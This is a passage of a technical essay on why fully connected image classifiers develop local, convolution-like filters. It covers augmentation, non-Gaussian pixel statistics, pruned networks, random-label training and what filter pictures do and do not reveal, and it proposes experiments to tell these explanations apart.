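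### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would compare augmentation with new photographs. Using a new photograph for every input in Bachmann and colleagues' augmented run would require 9.4 billion labelled images, about 31 times as many as JFT-300M contains. A smaller version of the test is possible with the images they already used. In each of the four runs in the table, the network receives 11.8 million inputs in batches of 512, which takes about 23,000 updates.

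| Run | Different photographs | Times each photograph appears | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, one pass | 11.8 million | 1 | No |
| Augmented, one pass | 11.8 million | 1 | Yes |
| Plain, repeated | 118,000 | 100 | No |
| Augmented, repeated | 118,000 | 100 | Yes |

The two single-pass runs use each photograph only once, so memorising individual images can't help the network with later ones. If the augmented run still produced more local filters, augmentation would have to do more than add examples. If the filters were equally local in both runs, but much less local in the plain run with repeated images, repetition would be the likely cause of the structureless filters. With Lion at the usual learning rate, a weight could move by up to 0.23 in these runs, about 46 times the standard deviation of the initial noise, so the filters could change enough to show a difference despite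 the limited number of updates.

A difference between the two single-pass runs could be due to either invariance or the altered images themselves. To find out which, we could choose one random crop of each photograph and use it in every epoch. This changes the images in the same way as ordinary cropping but does not increase their number or show the network several versions of the same photograph. We could also test shifts without enlargement, because they keep the fine detail.

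We should also test each augmentation alone on the full training set. MixUp creates a practically unlimited number of different inputs but adds no information about the pixel grid. If MixUp alone led to local filters, spatial invariance could not be the reason. Flips add information about the grid but only double the number of inputs. If flips alone made a large difference, the number of examples would be an unlikely explanation. Training with independent pixel noise would show whether the filters that Bricken and colleagues found also appear in a classifier.

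A test of this kind traced the strongly local attention in Santiago Toledo and Martínez's vision transformers to CutMix. For the 6-block MLP, four 800-epoch runs, each with a different augmentation (crops, flips, MixUp or pixel noise), would take about nine days in total on one graphics card.

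## Which properties of images produce local filters

An edge or a patch of grass can appear almost anywhere in a photograph, so a large collection of photographs looks roughly the same if we shift every image by a few pixels. A CNN has this symmetry built in. The symmetry of the data alone doesn't explain why an MLP would learn small filters that recur across the image, because a dataset can be perfectly shift-invariant and still give a network filters that cover the whole image.

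### Shift invariance leads to waves

Take a ring of greyscale pixels with an average value of zero. If the data are shift-invariant, the covariance of two pixels depends only on the distance d between them, so we can write it as c(d). Now multiply the covariance matrix by a filter that is a wave, with a whole number of periods around the ring. At pixel i the result is

Σⱼ c(i − j) cos(kj) = ĉ(k) cos(ki)

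where ĉ(k) = Σ c(d) cos(kd) is the same number at every pixel. The wave keeps its shape and changes only in size, which makes it a principal component with variance ĉ(k). The table shows this for a ring of four pixels, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours and 0.2 between opposite pixels.

| Filter | Covariance matrix times filter | Principal component? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 × (1, 1, 1, 1) | Yes |
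| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 × (1, 0, −1, 0) | Yes |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 × (1, −1, 1, −1) | Yes |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5) | No |

Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so the single bright pixel in the last row is not a principal component. If the pixels were uncorrelated, every filter would be a principal component.

A local filter is also a sum of waves, whose phases make them add up in one place and cancel everywhere else. The covariance of shift-invariant data gives the strength of each wave but not how the phases of different waves are related. Shifting every wave in every image by its own random amount would leave the covariance unchanged but remove the edges, because an edge is a place where many waves line up. Information about edges is therefore in the non-Gaussian statistics, the dependencies among three or more pixels.

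Redman and colleagues compared two methods on 50,000 photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. Principal component analysis, which uses only the covariance between pixels, produced waves that cover the whole image. Independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for weighted sums of pixels whose distributions are as far from Gaussian as possible, produced mostly local patterns.

### Artificial images with adjustable edges

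Ingrosso and Goldt tested the same idea on a classifier, using artificial images whose edges they could sharpen. They started from a smooth random image z with Gaussian pixel values, in which the correlation between two pixels at distance r is exp(−(r/ξ)²). The correlation length ξ sets the size of the light and dark blotches, and the image wraps around at its borders. They then passed every pixel through an S-shaped function:

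x = erf(gz/√2) / Z(g)

The function erf levels off at −1 and +1, and Z(g) keeps the variance of the pixels at 1. When the gain g is small, the function is nearly a straight line, and the image stays blurry and almost Gaussian. When g is large, most pixels take one of two extreme values, with sharp boundaries between light and dark regions.

The task was to distinguish 28 × 28 pixel images with a correlation length of 2.8 pixels from those with a correlation length of 5.6 pixels. Both classes were shift-invariant with the same mean, so no position was more informative than any other. The network had one layer of 100 hidden units, and training used each image only once.

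The network reached more than 98% accuracy. About half its units, those that detected the longer correlations, developed local filters. The other half developed filters that were rapidly varying waves across the whole image.

Ingrosso and Goldt also trained the same network on Gaussian clones of both classes. They computed the covariance after applying the S-shaped function to the images, so that the clones would match the final images in every pairwise statistic. Accuracy was slightly lower than on the originals. The units again divided into two equal groups, but none became local, and the inverse participation ratio (IPR) stayed close to zero throughout training. Because the originals and the clones were equally shift-invariant, the local filters must have come from the originals' non-Gaussian statistics.

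The local filters also had the other features of a convolution. In a version with rows of 100 pixels and 301 hidden units, the filters were spread across the whole row. A CNN trained on the same task learned filters of much the same shape, whether the maximum filter width was 9 or 59 pixels.

Some of these results depend on keeping the weights from the hidden units to the output fixed, as in the main experiments. When Ingrosso and Goldt trained those weights too, several filters became local early on but later acquired waves on top of the local pattern, so further training can make a network's filters less local.

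The filters also became local only after some training. In a network with 8 hidden units, a theory that treats the images as Gaussian predicted the test error correctly until about when the filters started to become local. Early in training, a network trained on the clones did just as well on the original images. These networks learned from pairwise statistics first and from the edges later. In such a case, a run that ends too soon will produce no local filters, however many images it uses. The number of updates could therefore affect localisation as well as smoothness in the networks of Bachmann and colleagues.

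### How four-pixel statistics concentrate a filter

To find the mechanism, Ingrosso and Goldt studied a single unit and replaced its S-shaped function with a cubic polynomial. Averaged over the images, and for a small learning rate, its filter changes as

dw/dt = ½ Σ (c₂ + c₄q) C w + ½ c₄ Σ ΔT(w, w, w)

Both sums run over the two classes. C is the covariance matrix of a class, and q = wᵀCw is the variance of the unit's weighted sum. The numbers c₂ and c₄ depend on the polynomial, the bias and the output weight, and c₂ also depends on the target. ΔT is the fourth-order cumulant, the average product of four pixels minus the part that pairs of pixels already explain:

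ΔT_ijkl = ⟨x_i x_j x_k x_l⟩ − C_ij C_kl − C_ik C_jl − C_il C_jk

It is zero for Gaussian data. ΔT(w, w, w) is the vector that results from multiplying three of its four indices by the filter.

On Gaussian data, only the first sum remains. The principal components of C are waves, so this sum multiplies each wave in the filter by its own growth factor. The filter stops changing when every wave has either an amplitude of zero or a growth factor of zero. All the growth factors depend on the same two values of q, one per class, so only a few can be zero at once. The other waves must have an amplitude of zero, so the filter ends up as a sum of a few waves.

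The effect of the cumulant is easier to see if we write it as a sum of patterns u₁, u₂, …, which Ingrosso and Goldt call factors, each with a coefficient γ. The second sum then pushes the filter towards every pattern in proportion to

c₄ γₖ (uₖ · w)³

Suppose the initial filter overlaps with one pattern by 0.2 and with another by 0.1, and both patterns have the same coefficient. Because the overlap is cubed, the push towards the first pattern is 8 times as strong as the push towards the second. With a linear rule, it would be only twice as strong. The gap widens at every step, so one pattern can come to dominate the filter.

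This requires c₄γ to be positive. With the bias of −1 that Ingrosso and Goldt used and a positive output weight, c₄ is negative. The cumulant of a pixel whose values cluster at two extremes is also negative, so c₄γ is positive.

Independent pixels are the simplest case that shows why these patterns are local when the principal components are not. Their covariance matrix is the identity, which we can write as a sum over either single pixels or waves. Their fourth-order cumulant is nonzero only where all four indices are the same pixel, and we can write it as such a sum only over single pixels. In images with larger blotches, the patterns widen into bumps.

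The simulations matched this account. As the gain rose, the trained filter became local together with the cumulant's leading pattern. When Ingrosso and Goldt removed the cumulant from the equation, the filter did not become local at any gain. When they increased the correlation length, the filter and the leading pattern both widened, although the filter stayed somewhat narrower.

### Why the number of images matters

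A training set gives only an estimate of the cumulant. Ingrosso and Goldt computed the leading patterns from datasets of different sizes and found that the patterns became local only when there were enough images. With too few images, coincidences among distant pixels obscured the local structure.

Estimating a fourth-order cumulant takes a lot of data because it has so many entries. For 100 pixels, a covariance matrix has 5,050 distinct entries and the cumulant has about 4.4 million. For the 12,288 pixel values in Bachmann and colleagues' images, the covariance matrix has about 75 million and the cumulant about 950 trillion. A network doesn't need every entry to be accurate, but the difference shows why a training set can be large enough to produce smooth filters and still too small to produce local ones.

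A larger dataset can therefore improve the estimate of the cumulant in a way that extra training cannot. Repeating the same images leaves their cumulant and its errors unchanged. Random shifts can reduce the errors, because each photograph then contributes the same local pattern at several positions. If this mechanism also operates in MLPs trained on photographs, crops could promote localisation just by improving this estimate.

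We can't tell from the experiments on artificial images how many photographs would be enough. Ingrosso and Goldt used 100,000 images per pixel to train the networks whose filters tiled the image, but saw early localisation in another network with only 1,000 per pixel. Bachmann and colleagues had about 960 photographs per pixel value. Photographs also contain structure at many scales, whereas each class of artificial images has a single correlation length.

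### The condition on pixel values

Ingrosso and Goldt showed that non-Gaussian statistics can make filters local, but not which of these statistics do. Lufkin and colleagues derived a more specific condition for a single unit that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The unit is trained to output 1 for images with the longer correlation length and 0 for the others. The data must be shift-invariant, distant pixels must be nearly independent, and an image and its negative must be equally likely.

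The difficult part of the gradient for weight i is the average of pixel i over those images of class 1 that activate the unit. Lufkin and colleagues calculated it as follows:

1. Fix the value of pixel i.
2. Treat the unit's weighted sum, given this value, as Gaussian. This is reasonable early in training, when the sum consists of many small and weakly dependent terms. Its mean is proportional to the value of pixel i.
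3. Calculate the probability that the sum is positive.
4. Average over all values of pixel i.

If the pixels have variance 1 and τ is the learning rate, the result is

(2/τ) dw/dt = φ(a) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w

Here Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, and aᵢ is the correlation between pixel i and the unit's weighted sum in class 1. The last term depends only on pairwise statistics and mainly limits the size of the weights. The function φ determines whether the filter becomes local:

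φ(a) = E[X erf(Xa / √(2(1 − a²)))]

X is the value of a single pixel. The distribution of pixel values therefore controls localisation, through its kurtosis κ. For small a,

φ(a) ≈ √(2/π) (a + (3 − κ)a³/6)

A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, which makes φ a straight line. The excess kurtosis, κ − 3, is negative if the values cluster at two extremes and positive if most are near zero and a few are very large. The table gives φ for three kinds of pixel with variance 1. The last kind is zero 90% of the time and otherwise √10 or −√10.

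| Correlation a | Pixels of −1 or +1 (excess −2) | Gaussian pixels (excess 0) | Mostly zero pixels (excess +7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.079 |
| 0.5 | 0.436 | 0.399 | 0.295 |
| 0.9 | 0.961 | 0.718 | 0.316 |

When pixels take only two values, φ rises faster than a straight line, so the parts of the filter that already correlate best with the unit's response grow disproportionately, and the filter contracts around them. When most pixels are zero, φ levels off, which limits the growth of the strongest parts.

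Lufkin and colleagues conclude that a filter becomes local if the excess kurtosis of the pixels is sufficiently negative, but not if it is sufficiently positive. They don't give an exact threshold, because φ can rise faster than a straight line for some values of a and more slowly for others.

In simulations with 30 random starts at each setting, the IPR was close to 1 when excess kurtosis was clearly negative and close to zero when it was positive. The equation describes only early training, but in 26 of 28 runs on two-valued data it also predicted exactly where the final filter would peak. The rule also held in networks with 10 hidden units, where an excess kurtosis of −0.93 gave local filters and one of 3.28 gave slow waves. When the output weights were trainable, some filters stayed spread out even on data that favoured local ones.

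This agrees with Ingrosso and Goldt's experiments, because changing the gain in those experiments changes the kurtosis of the pixel values. At a gain near zero, the pixel values are Gaussian. At a gain of 1, they are uniformly distributed, with an excess kurtosis of −1.2, and at very high gains the excess kurtosis approaches −2.

The two accounts differ on whether being non-Gaussian is enough. Multiplying each image in a Gaussian dataset by its own random contrast can make the dataset strongly non-Gaussian, but the distribution of a weighted sum still depends on the filter only through the sum's variance. The covariance again determines how the filter develops, and Lufkin and colleagues proved that the filter becomes a wave under mild conditions. They confirmed this on three datasets of this general kind, called elliptical, where a wave matched the trained filter to within 4% to 10%. In one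 of them, the unit's weighted sum had infinite kurtosis, so a weighted sum can be far from Gaussian even when the filter isn't local.

Photographs also vary in contrast, so some of their non-Gaussian statistics do not help produce local filters. We cannot infer that a classifier will learn local filters just because ICA finds local patterns. ICA works with excess kurtosis of either sign, and Lufkin and colleagues obtained local ICA patterns from artificial data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66.

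By this mechanism, MixUp should weaken localisation, because an equal blend of two independent images has half the excess kurtosis of the originals.

### Local masks from plain photographs

The evidence from photographs comes mainly from pruned networks. Pellegrini and Biroli trained an MLP with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on ImageNet32, the 1.28 million ImageNet-1k images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. They deliberately used no augmentation. They then applied iterative magnitude pruning, which repeatedly deletes the smallest weights and retrains the rest.

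Accuracy rose from less than 9% to more than 12% as pruning removed about 99% of the weights, compared with 0.1% for guessing. First-layer units kept an average of 31 of their 3,072 connections, but some kept far more. In the 30 units with the most connections, the remaining connections lay close together, sometimes in two mirror-image groups. Many of these patterns were lines, with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, and similar patterns appeared at several positions. Units with about 20 connections showed no such structure. Removing the most connected units reduced accuracy much faster than removing the least connected ones, so the network relied on the local filters.

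Unaugmented photographs therefore contain enough information to produce local filters, even with about a ninth as many images as Bachmann and colleagues had. An ordinary MLP may also have some local structure before repeated pruning makes it visible. When Redman and colleagues trained a similar network once and deleted 97.2% of its weights in a single step, the remaining connections were still closer together than in a randomly pruned network, so the largest weights had begun to cluster during one ordinary training run. Filters that look like noise in a picture could contain the same weak clustering. Pruning Bachmann and colleagues' unaugmented network in one step would show whether its filters do.

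Pellegrini and Biroli also varied the number of images, down to 2% of the dataset. With fewer images, the masks became steadily less local until they resembled random pruning. At 30% of the data, only the more connected units still had local masks. Pellegrini and Biroli report 100,000 updates per run and mention no shorter runs for smaller datasets. If all runs were that long, the networks trained on fewer images had just as many updates, so this experiment avoids the main problem with Bachmann and colleagues' pictures. With 5% of the data, each image would have appeared about 1,560 times, and this repetition did not make up for the missing images.

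Pellegrini and Biroli attribute the loss of locality to random weight fluctuations, which are larger with less data. This explanation is consistent with locality requiring an accurate estimate of the cumulant, although they did not measure cumulants.

Local filters also depend on the labels. In another experiment, Pellegrini and Biroli used the same photographs but merged the 1,000 classes into 10, either by meaning, such as dogs or vehicles, or at random. The network reached 36% accuracy on the meaningful groups and developed local masks. On the random groups it reached at most 13%, and its masks had no local structure. Image statistics alone are therefore not enough to produce local filters. The network must also be able to learn something general from the labels, because memorising them does not require local features.

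Pellegrini and Biroli also tested shift invariance on photographs, by moving each image a random distance in both directions and wrapping it around at the borders. This makes every position equivalent on average. The masks were still local overall, but many contained stripes and patches that repeated at regular intervals. Pellegrini and Biroli suggest that the edge-like masks from ordinary photographs arise when such patterns combine with the uneven distribution of content across the frame. If so, a departure from shift invariance helps make the filters compact. But the comparison is imperfect, because wrapping creates artificial edges and the best network kept about 8% of its weights instead of 1%.

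### Removing the edges from photographs

To test whether the local masks depend on non-Gaussian statistics, Redman and colleagues pruned networks trained on ImageNet32 and on a Gaussian clone of it. The networks had two hidden layers, and ten rounds of pruning left 2.8% of the weights. Training on ImageNet32 produced local masks, while training on the clone produced much wider masks with no visible structure. They estimated mask width from the distances between connected pixels. The result held in three repetitions.

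This comparison applies Ingrosso and Goldt's approach to photographs, but the clone is less exact. Redman and colleagues fitted a separate Gaussian to each class and colour channel, using about 100 images per class. An image has 1,024 pixels, but a covariance matrix estimated from 100 images has variance in at most 99 directions. The clone therefore lacks many of the photographs' pairwise statistics, as well as their edges. Fitting the colours separately also appears to remove the correlations between them.

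Pellegrini and Biroli's experiment with random groups suggests another explanation. If the network could only memorise the clone's labels, that alone would keep it from forming local masks. We would need its test accuracy on the clone to rule this out, but Redman and colleagues built the clone to study locality, not accuracy. A clone fitted to all 1.28 million images would also be a fairer comparison, since each class's covariance would be estimated from more than ten times as many images.

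Redman and colleagues also tracked the kurtosis of the units' weighted sums. It rose in almost every round of iterative pruning, and it rose more than when they removed the same number of weights in one step. It did not rise significantly when they removed weights at random, so having fewer connections does not by itself explain the increase.

They then removed single weights and recalculated the kurtosis. On average, deleting a weight just before the round in which pruning would remove it made the distribution less Gaussian, while deleting it in earlier rounds made the distribution more Gaussian. They take this as evidence that pruning removes weights in an order that maximises non-Gaussian responses. However, they tested one weight at a time, and each round removes 30% of them together, so it remains unproven that the order maximises non-Gaussianity. Locality could also explain part of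 the rise in kurtosis. A sum over the whole image tends to be Gaussian because it averages many nearly independent regions, but a sum over a few neighbouring pixels lacks this averaging.

Lufkin and colleagues require the values of single pixels to have a kurtosis below 3. Redman and colleagues see a conflict with this because they found a kurtosis above 3 in the pruned networks, but they measured weighted sums of pixels, so the condition and the finding can both hold. Pixel brightness lies between fixed limits, so its kurtosis can easily be below 3. A local edge filter gives a response near zero in even areas and a large one at an occasional edge, which produces a high kurtosis. Measuring the kurtosis of single pixels in ImageNet32 would show whether the photographs meet Lufkin and colleagues' condition.

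### Local filters and convolutions

In 2023, Bachmann and colleagues published pictures of local filters from fully connected networks trained without specially designed regularisation. Ingrosso and Goldt had written a year earlier that fully connected classifiers do not develop "any of the hallmarks of convolutions" without such regularisation.

*Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* (2019) is part of the support for the earlier statement. In it, d'Ascoli, Sagun, Biroli and Bruna embedded CNNs in fully connected networks. According to Ingrosso and Goldt, gradient descent from random fully connected weights does not reach the convolutional solutions. Neyshabur says more cautiously that these solutions are difficult to reach. Pellegrini and Biroli add that an MLP given a CNN's features can become more accurate than the CNN, so such solutions are useful to an MLP even though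 training from random weights doesn't reach them.

None of this rules out local filters. A network whose filters were a few hundred compact bumps of different shapes would still be far from a convolution, because the bumps would not share weights. So Bachmann and colleagues' pictures do not contradict d'Ascoli and colleagues.

The filters conflict with the statement that no hallmark develops, if they are as local as they look, but they are not evidence of the other two hallmarks, shared weights and tiling. The statement also summarised experience up to 2022, when the classifiers in question had been trained on far fewer photographs, and it did not rule out local filters. A larger training set with augmentation may have produced a new result.

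Bachmann and colleagues' networks have too few first-layer units to repeat a filter at every pixel, but enough to tile the image with filters spaced further apart. The largest has 1,024 units for 4,096 pixel positions, which is enough for one kind of filter at every second pixel in each direction, or 16 kinds at every eighth pixel. At the wider spacing, filters 8 pixels wide would still cover the image. Ingrosso and Goldt saw tiling emerge as the number of units approached the number of pixels, so training may not produce it with only a quarter as many units as pixels.

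The cumulant mechanism also makes it unclear which weights to examine, because it requires a nonlinear function that acts on each unit's weighted sum separately. Bachmann and colleagues' bottleneck MLP has no such function directly after its first layer. The first units that have one are inside the first block. Apart from the normalisation, the pixel pattern for each of those units is a weighted sum of all the first-layer filters. We can compute these combined patterns by including the normalisation's fixed scaling and then multiplying the two weight matrices. If non-Gaussian statistics produce local filters in this network, the combined patterns should be at least as local as the first-layer filters. They are also the right place to look for shared weights and tiling, because there are four times as many of them as first-layer filters.

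## What filter pictures reveal about what a network has learned

Even if careful measurements confirmed that augmentation makes an MLP's filters local, we still wouldn't know what the network had learned. A network can have structured filters without having learned anything about its task, and it can learn something about its task while its filters look noisy. A filter's picture also may not show a feature that the network uses.

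### The same structure from random labels

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, compared the first layers of CNNs by their energy profiles. For K filters w₁, …, w_K and a principal component uᵢ of the image patches, scaled to length 1, the profile is

eᵢ² = (1/K) Σ (wₖ · uᵢ)²

where the sum runs over all the filters. A large eᵢ means that the filters respond strongly to component i, relative to how much of it an image contains. Independent random weights give a flat profile because they favour no direction. In trained CNNs, Chowers and Weiss found a peak at medium-sized patterns, with weaker responses to the smoothest and the most fine-grained ones.

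They then correlated the profiles of different networks. Most of these networks were versions of VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16. The comparison between designs used ResNet18, a CNN whose layers add corrections to their input. CelebA is a collection of celebrity face photographs.

| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starts | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
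| Different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Trained filters and initial filters | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

A network trained on random labels can only memorise them, because nothing in the images predicts them. Yet replacing the true labels with random ones changed the profile less than switching from VGG11 to ResNet18 did. A profile far from the one at random initialisation therefore does not prove that a CNN has learned to recognise anything.

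To explain this, Chowers and Weiss analysed a CNN with one convolutional layer and no nonlinear function, which averages its responses over all positions. Such a network depends only on the average of its filters, so it learns in the same way as the single linear unit we used to study initial noise. They assume that the labels are uncorrelated with every principal component of the patches, and that different patches of an image are uncorrelated with each other. In a finite dataset, chance correlations remain, with a typical size proportional to λᵢ, and the network fits those. With learning rate η and small initial weights, the profile after t updates is

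eᵢ = c (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ) / λᵢ

where c is the same for every component. The table gives eᵢ/c for small learning rates.

| Variance of the component | ηt = 1 | ηt = 100 | ηt = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 63 |

Early in training, the filters respond mostly to smooth patterns. The peak of eᵢ later moves to finer ones, and it always lies at the component whose variance is about 1.26/(ηt). After unlimited training, eᵢ is proportional to 1/λᵢ. The filters then perform *whitening*, giving weak components larger weights so that every component contributes equally to the variance of the responses. The same 1/λᵢ appeared when a linear unit fitted random targets.

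The formula also describes real CNNs well. Chowers and Weiss chose the number of updates that gave the best match, and the correlation between the formula's predictions and the measured profiles was 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on CelebA and 0.90 on ImageNet. The networks' responses were also partly whitened. Pixels 10 apart had a correlation above 0.5 in the original colours. Random filters hardly changed this, but trained filters reduced it to about 0.2.

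The labels do affect the profile if they depend on the strength of a single component. In another experiment, Chowers and Weiss sorted the CIFAR-10 images into ten classes of equal size by how much of the 15th component their patches contained. Training on these labels gave a profile that had about zero correlation with the profile from random labels. In ordinary datasets, a patch's components are almost uncorrelated with the image's class, so the profile mostly reflects the images and the training algorithm.

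### What random labels do in a fully connected network

These CNNs had filters of 3 × 3 or 7 × 7 pixels by design, so the experiments can't show whether random labels would make an MLP's filters local. The energy profile couldn't detect it anyway. If we replace the filters with mixtures of one another by multiplying the weight matrix W by a rotation R, the profile stays the same, because

(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW

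and the profile depends only on WᵀW. For example, take the ring of four pixels with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours and 0.2 between opposite pixels. Both of these sets of filters whiten its images:

| Filter | Set of waves | Set of local filters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.34, 0.34, 0.34, 0.34) | (1.29, −0.39, 0.17, −0.39) |
| 2 | (0.79, 0, −0.79, 0) | (−0.39, 1.29, −0.39, 0.17) |
| 3 | (0, 0.79, 0, −0.79) | (0.17, −0.39, 1.29, −0.39) |
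| 4 | (1.12, −1.12, 1.12, −1.12) | (−0.39, 0.17, −0.39, 1.29) |

The filters on the right all have the same pattern, a bright pixel with darker neighbours, and they tile the ring. The filters on the left are not localised, but the two energy profiles are identical. Chowers and Weiss value the profile's insensitivity to this difference, because two networks whose filters differ only by a rotation pass on the same information. The profile is therefore useful for studying smoothness but not localisation or tiling.

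Random labels can give an MLP's filters some spatial structure, at least in theory. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, proved a result that covers fully connected networks as well as CNNs. It assumes Gaussian images with mean zero, initial weights that favour no direction, and stochastic gradient descent. Suppose we reverse the sign of one principal component in every image. The reversed images are just as probable as the originals, and the labels are random in both cases, so training must be equally likely to end with a filter w or with the same filter with that component reversed. If wᵢ and wⱼ are a filter's weights along two components with different variances, it follows that

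E[wᵢwⱼ] = −E[wᵢwⱼ] = 0

The weights along different components are therefore uncorrelated, and the filters have the same principal components as the images. Training determines only how strong each component is in the filters. For shift-invariant images, the components are waves. If training strengthens the low-frequency waves more than the high-frequency ones, neighbouring weights become similar and the filters become smoother than noise, even though the network has nothing to learn about the classes.

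Maennel and colleagues measured these strengths in 50 small fully connected networks trained on artificial Gaussian data. The strength rose and then fell as the component's variance increased. They suggest that networks learn components with a large variance faster, but that components with a very large variance would dominate the others, so training limits their strength. Their proof doesn't cover the Lion optimizer, which treats the pixel axes differently from other directions. Like the energy profile, the proof concerns only pairs of weights, so it can't be used to distinguish local filters from waves.

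The closest test of localisation in an MLP suggests the opposite. Pellegrini and Biroli obtained local masks when they merged the ImageNet classes into ten meaningful groups, but not when they merged them arbitrarily, by the last digit of each class's number. The network had ample time to fit the arbitrary groups, because each round of pruning included 300,000 training updates. Pruning improved accuracy only on the meaningful groups.

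So localisation may be better evidence of useful learning than smoothness. However, the arbitrary groups kept all the photographs of each class together, which is a milder change than giving every image a random label. Pellegrini and Biroli studied pruned networks and used no augmentation, and augmentation may change the result.

In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) showed how large the effect of data augmentation can be when a network is trained on random labels. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, removed its last layers, and classified each test image by the true labels of the 20 training images for which the remaining layers gave the most similar outputs.

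| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 40.6% |
| Random labels, no augmentation | 12.4% |
| Random labels, augmentation | 76.2% |
| True labels, no augmentation | 83.6% |
| True labels, augmentation | 91.3% |

When a network memorised random labels without augmentation, its outputs were less useful than those of a network with random weights. With crops, flips, colour changes and MixUp, its outputs were nearly as useful as those of a network trained on true labels. Anagnostidis and colleagues explain that the network lacks the capacity to memorise every altered version of every image, so it has to use what the versions of one image have in common.

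If the same happens in MLPs, augmentation could produce local filters even when the labels contain no information about the classes. The filters would then show that the network had learned which photographs are versions of each other, but not how ships differ from frogs.

We could find out by training MLPs on true and on random labels, each with and without augmentation, and comparing how local their filters are. CIFAR-10 would be a better choice than the 12 million images, because memorising random labels takes a long time even with a small dataset. In one run with augmentation, Anagnostidis and colleagues saw no progress for 3,000 epochs and then rapid improvement, so we would learn little from a run that stopped before that point.

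### Noisy filters in accurate networks

Chowers and Weiss also trained VGG networks of several depths on CIFAR-10 with the first layer frozen at its random starting weights. In the deeper networks, freezing made almost no difference to loss or accuracy on either training or new images. The later layers had learned to compensate, so someone who looked only at the first-layer filters could have wrongly concluded that training had failed.

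Freezing the first layer does little harm here because the layer loses little information, whatever its filters look like. A patch of 3 × 3 pixels has 27 colour values, and the first layer computes 64 weighted sums of them. Sixty-four random sums are enough to work out all 27 values, and they usually remain enough after the nonlinear function has set about half of them to zero.

An MLP's first layer reduces 12,288 input values to at most 1,024, so it must discard information that no later layer can recover. We should therefore expect a frozen random first layer to hurt an MLP more than a deep CNN. But the MLP that Bachmann and colleagues trained without augmentation did far better than guessing on CIFAR-100 with largely structureless filters, so noisy filters don't rule out useful learning in an MLP either.

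The training may also have affected the filters in a way that pictures of individual filters don't show. Maennel and colleagues trained 70 CNNs on random labels and plotted a random selection of their 5 × 5 filters. The principal components of all 4,480 filters closely resembled those of the image patches, but the resemblance was not obvious in the individual filters.

This hidden structure was useful. Pre-training on random labels made a small CNN learn a new task faster, even after Maennel and colleagues had scaled the weights back to their original size. They obtained almost the same benefit without pre-training by drawing the initial filters at random from a Gaussian distribution with the learned covariance, so the benefit can only have come from the statistics of the set of filters.

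A noisy picture can even belong to a unit whose response is mostly about a smooth pattern. The variance of a unit's response is

Var(w · x) = Σ λᵢ²wᵢ²

where wᵢ is again the filter's weight along component i. Consider a filter with a weight of 1 along one smooth component with variance 1, and a weight of 1 along each of 1,000 fine-grained components with variance 0.0001. The fine-grained components hold 99.9% of the filter's squared weight, so its picture looks like noise. But they contribute only 0.1 to the variance of the response, while the smooth component contributes 1. About 91% of the variance comes from a pattern that we can't see in the picture.

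A second picture would show what the unit responds to. If we multiply every image by the unit's response to it and average the results, we get Cw, where C is the covariance matrix of the images. This multiplies each weight wᵢ by λᵢ², which makes the grain in our example almost invisible. But we should also draw this picture for the initial weights, because Cw looks smooth even for a random filter. Only a difference between the two pictures would show that training had changed what the unit responds to.

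Pictures of first-layer filters also show little about later layers. When Anagnostidis and colleagues trained on random labels without augmentation, they repeated their nearest-neighbour test at several depths. Accuracy fell only from 36.9% before training to 34.3% afterwards at the earliest point, but from 24.2% to 10.5%, which is close to guessing, at the last. Most of the damage from memorisation was in the later layers.

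### Different pictures of the same network

Even a clear picture of an edge or a spot may not show a feature that the network uses. In Bachmann and colleagues' bottleneck MLP, we can replace all the filter pictures without changing the network's output for any image.

The first layer multiplies the pixel values by W and passes the result z to the first block, which adds W₂σ(W₁LN(z)) to it. The normalisation LN sets the mean of the units' values to 0 and their variance to 1, then applies a learned scale and shift to each unit. We can ignore the scale and shift here because we can build them into W₁ and its constants.

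Let R be a rotation that leaves the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged. We can now change the network as follows:

1. Replace W with RW and rotate the layer's constants in the same way, so that z becomes Rz.
2. Leave the normalisation as it is. R changes neither the mean nor the standard deviation of the units, so the normalised vector is the old one multiplied by R.
3. Replace W₁ with W₁Rᵀ. Since RᵀR is the identity matrix, the nonlinear function receives the same numbers as before.
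4. Replace W₂ with RW₂ and rotate its constants. The block then adds a rotated correction to a rotated input, so its output is the old one multiplied by R.
5. Treat all the other blocks in the same way, and multiply the weights of the final layer by Rᵀ on the right.

The class scores are exactly the same as before, but every filter can be different. Here is an example with three units and filters f₁, f₂ and f₃:

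| New filter | Weight of f₁ | Weight of f₂ | Weight of f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| 2 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |

If the old units had the values 3, 0 and 0, the new ones have the values 2, −1 and 2. The mean is 1 and the variance is 2 in both cases, as step 2 requires. Suppose each old filter was a single spot in a different corner of the image, and all three spots were equally strong. Each new filter then contains all three spots, one of them with its sign reversed, and its inverse participation ratio is 41% of the old value.

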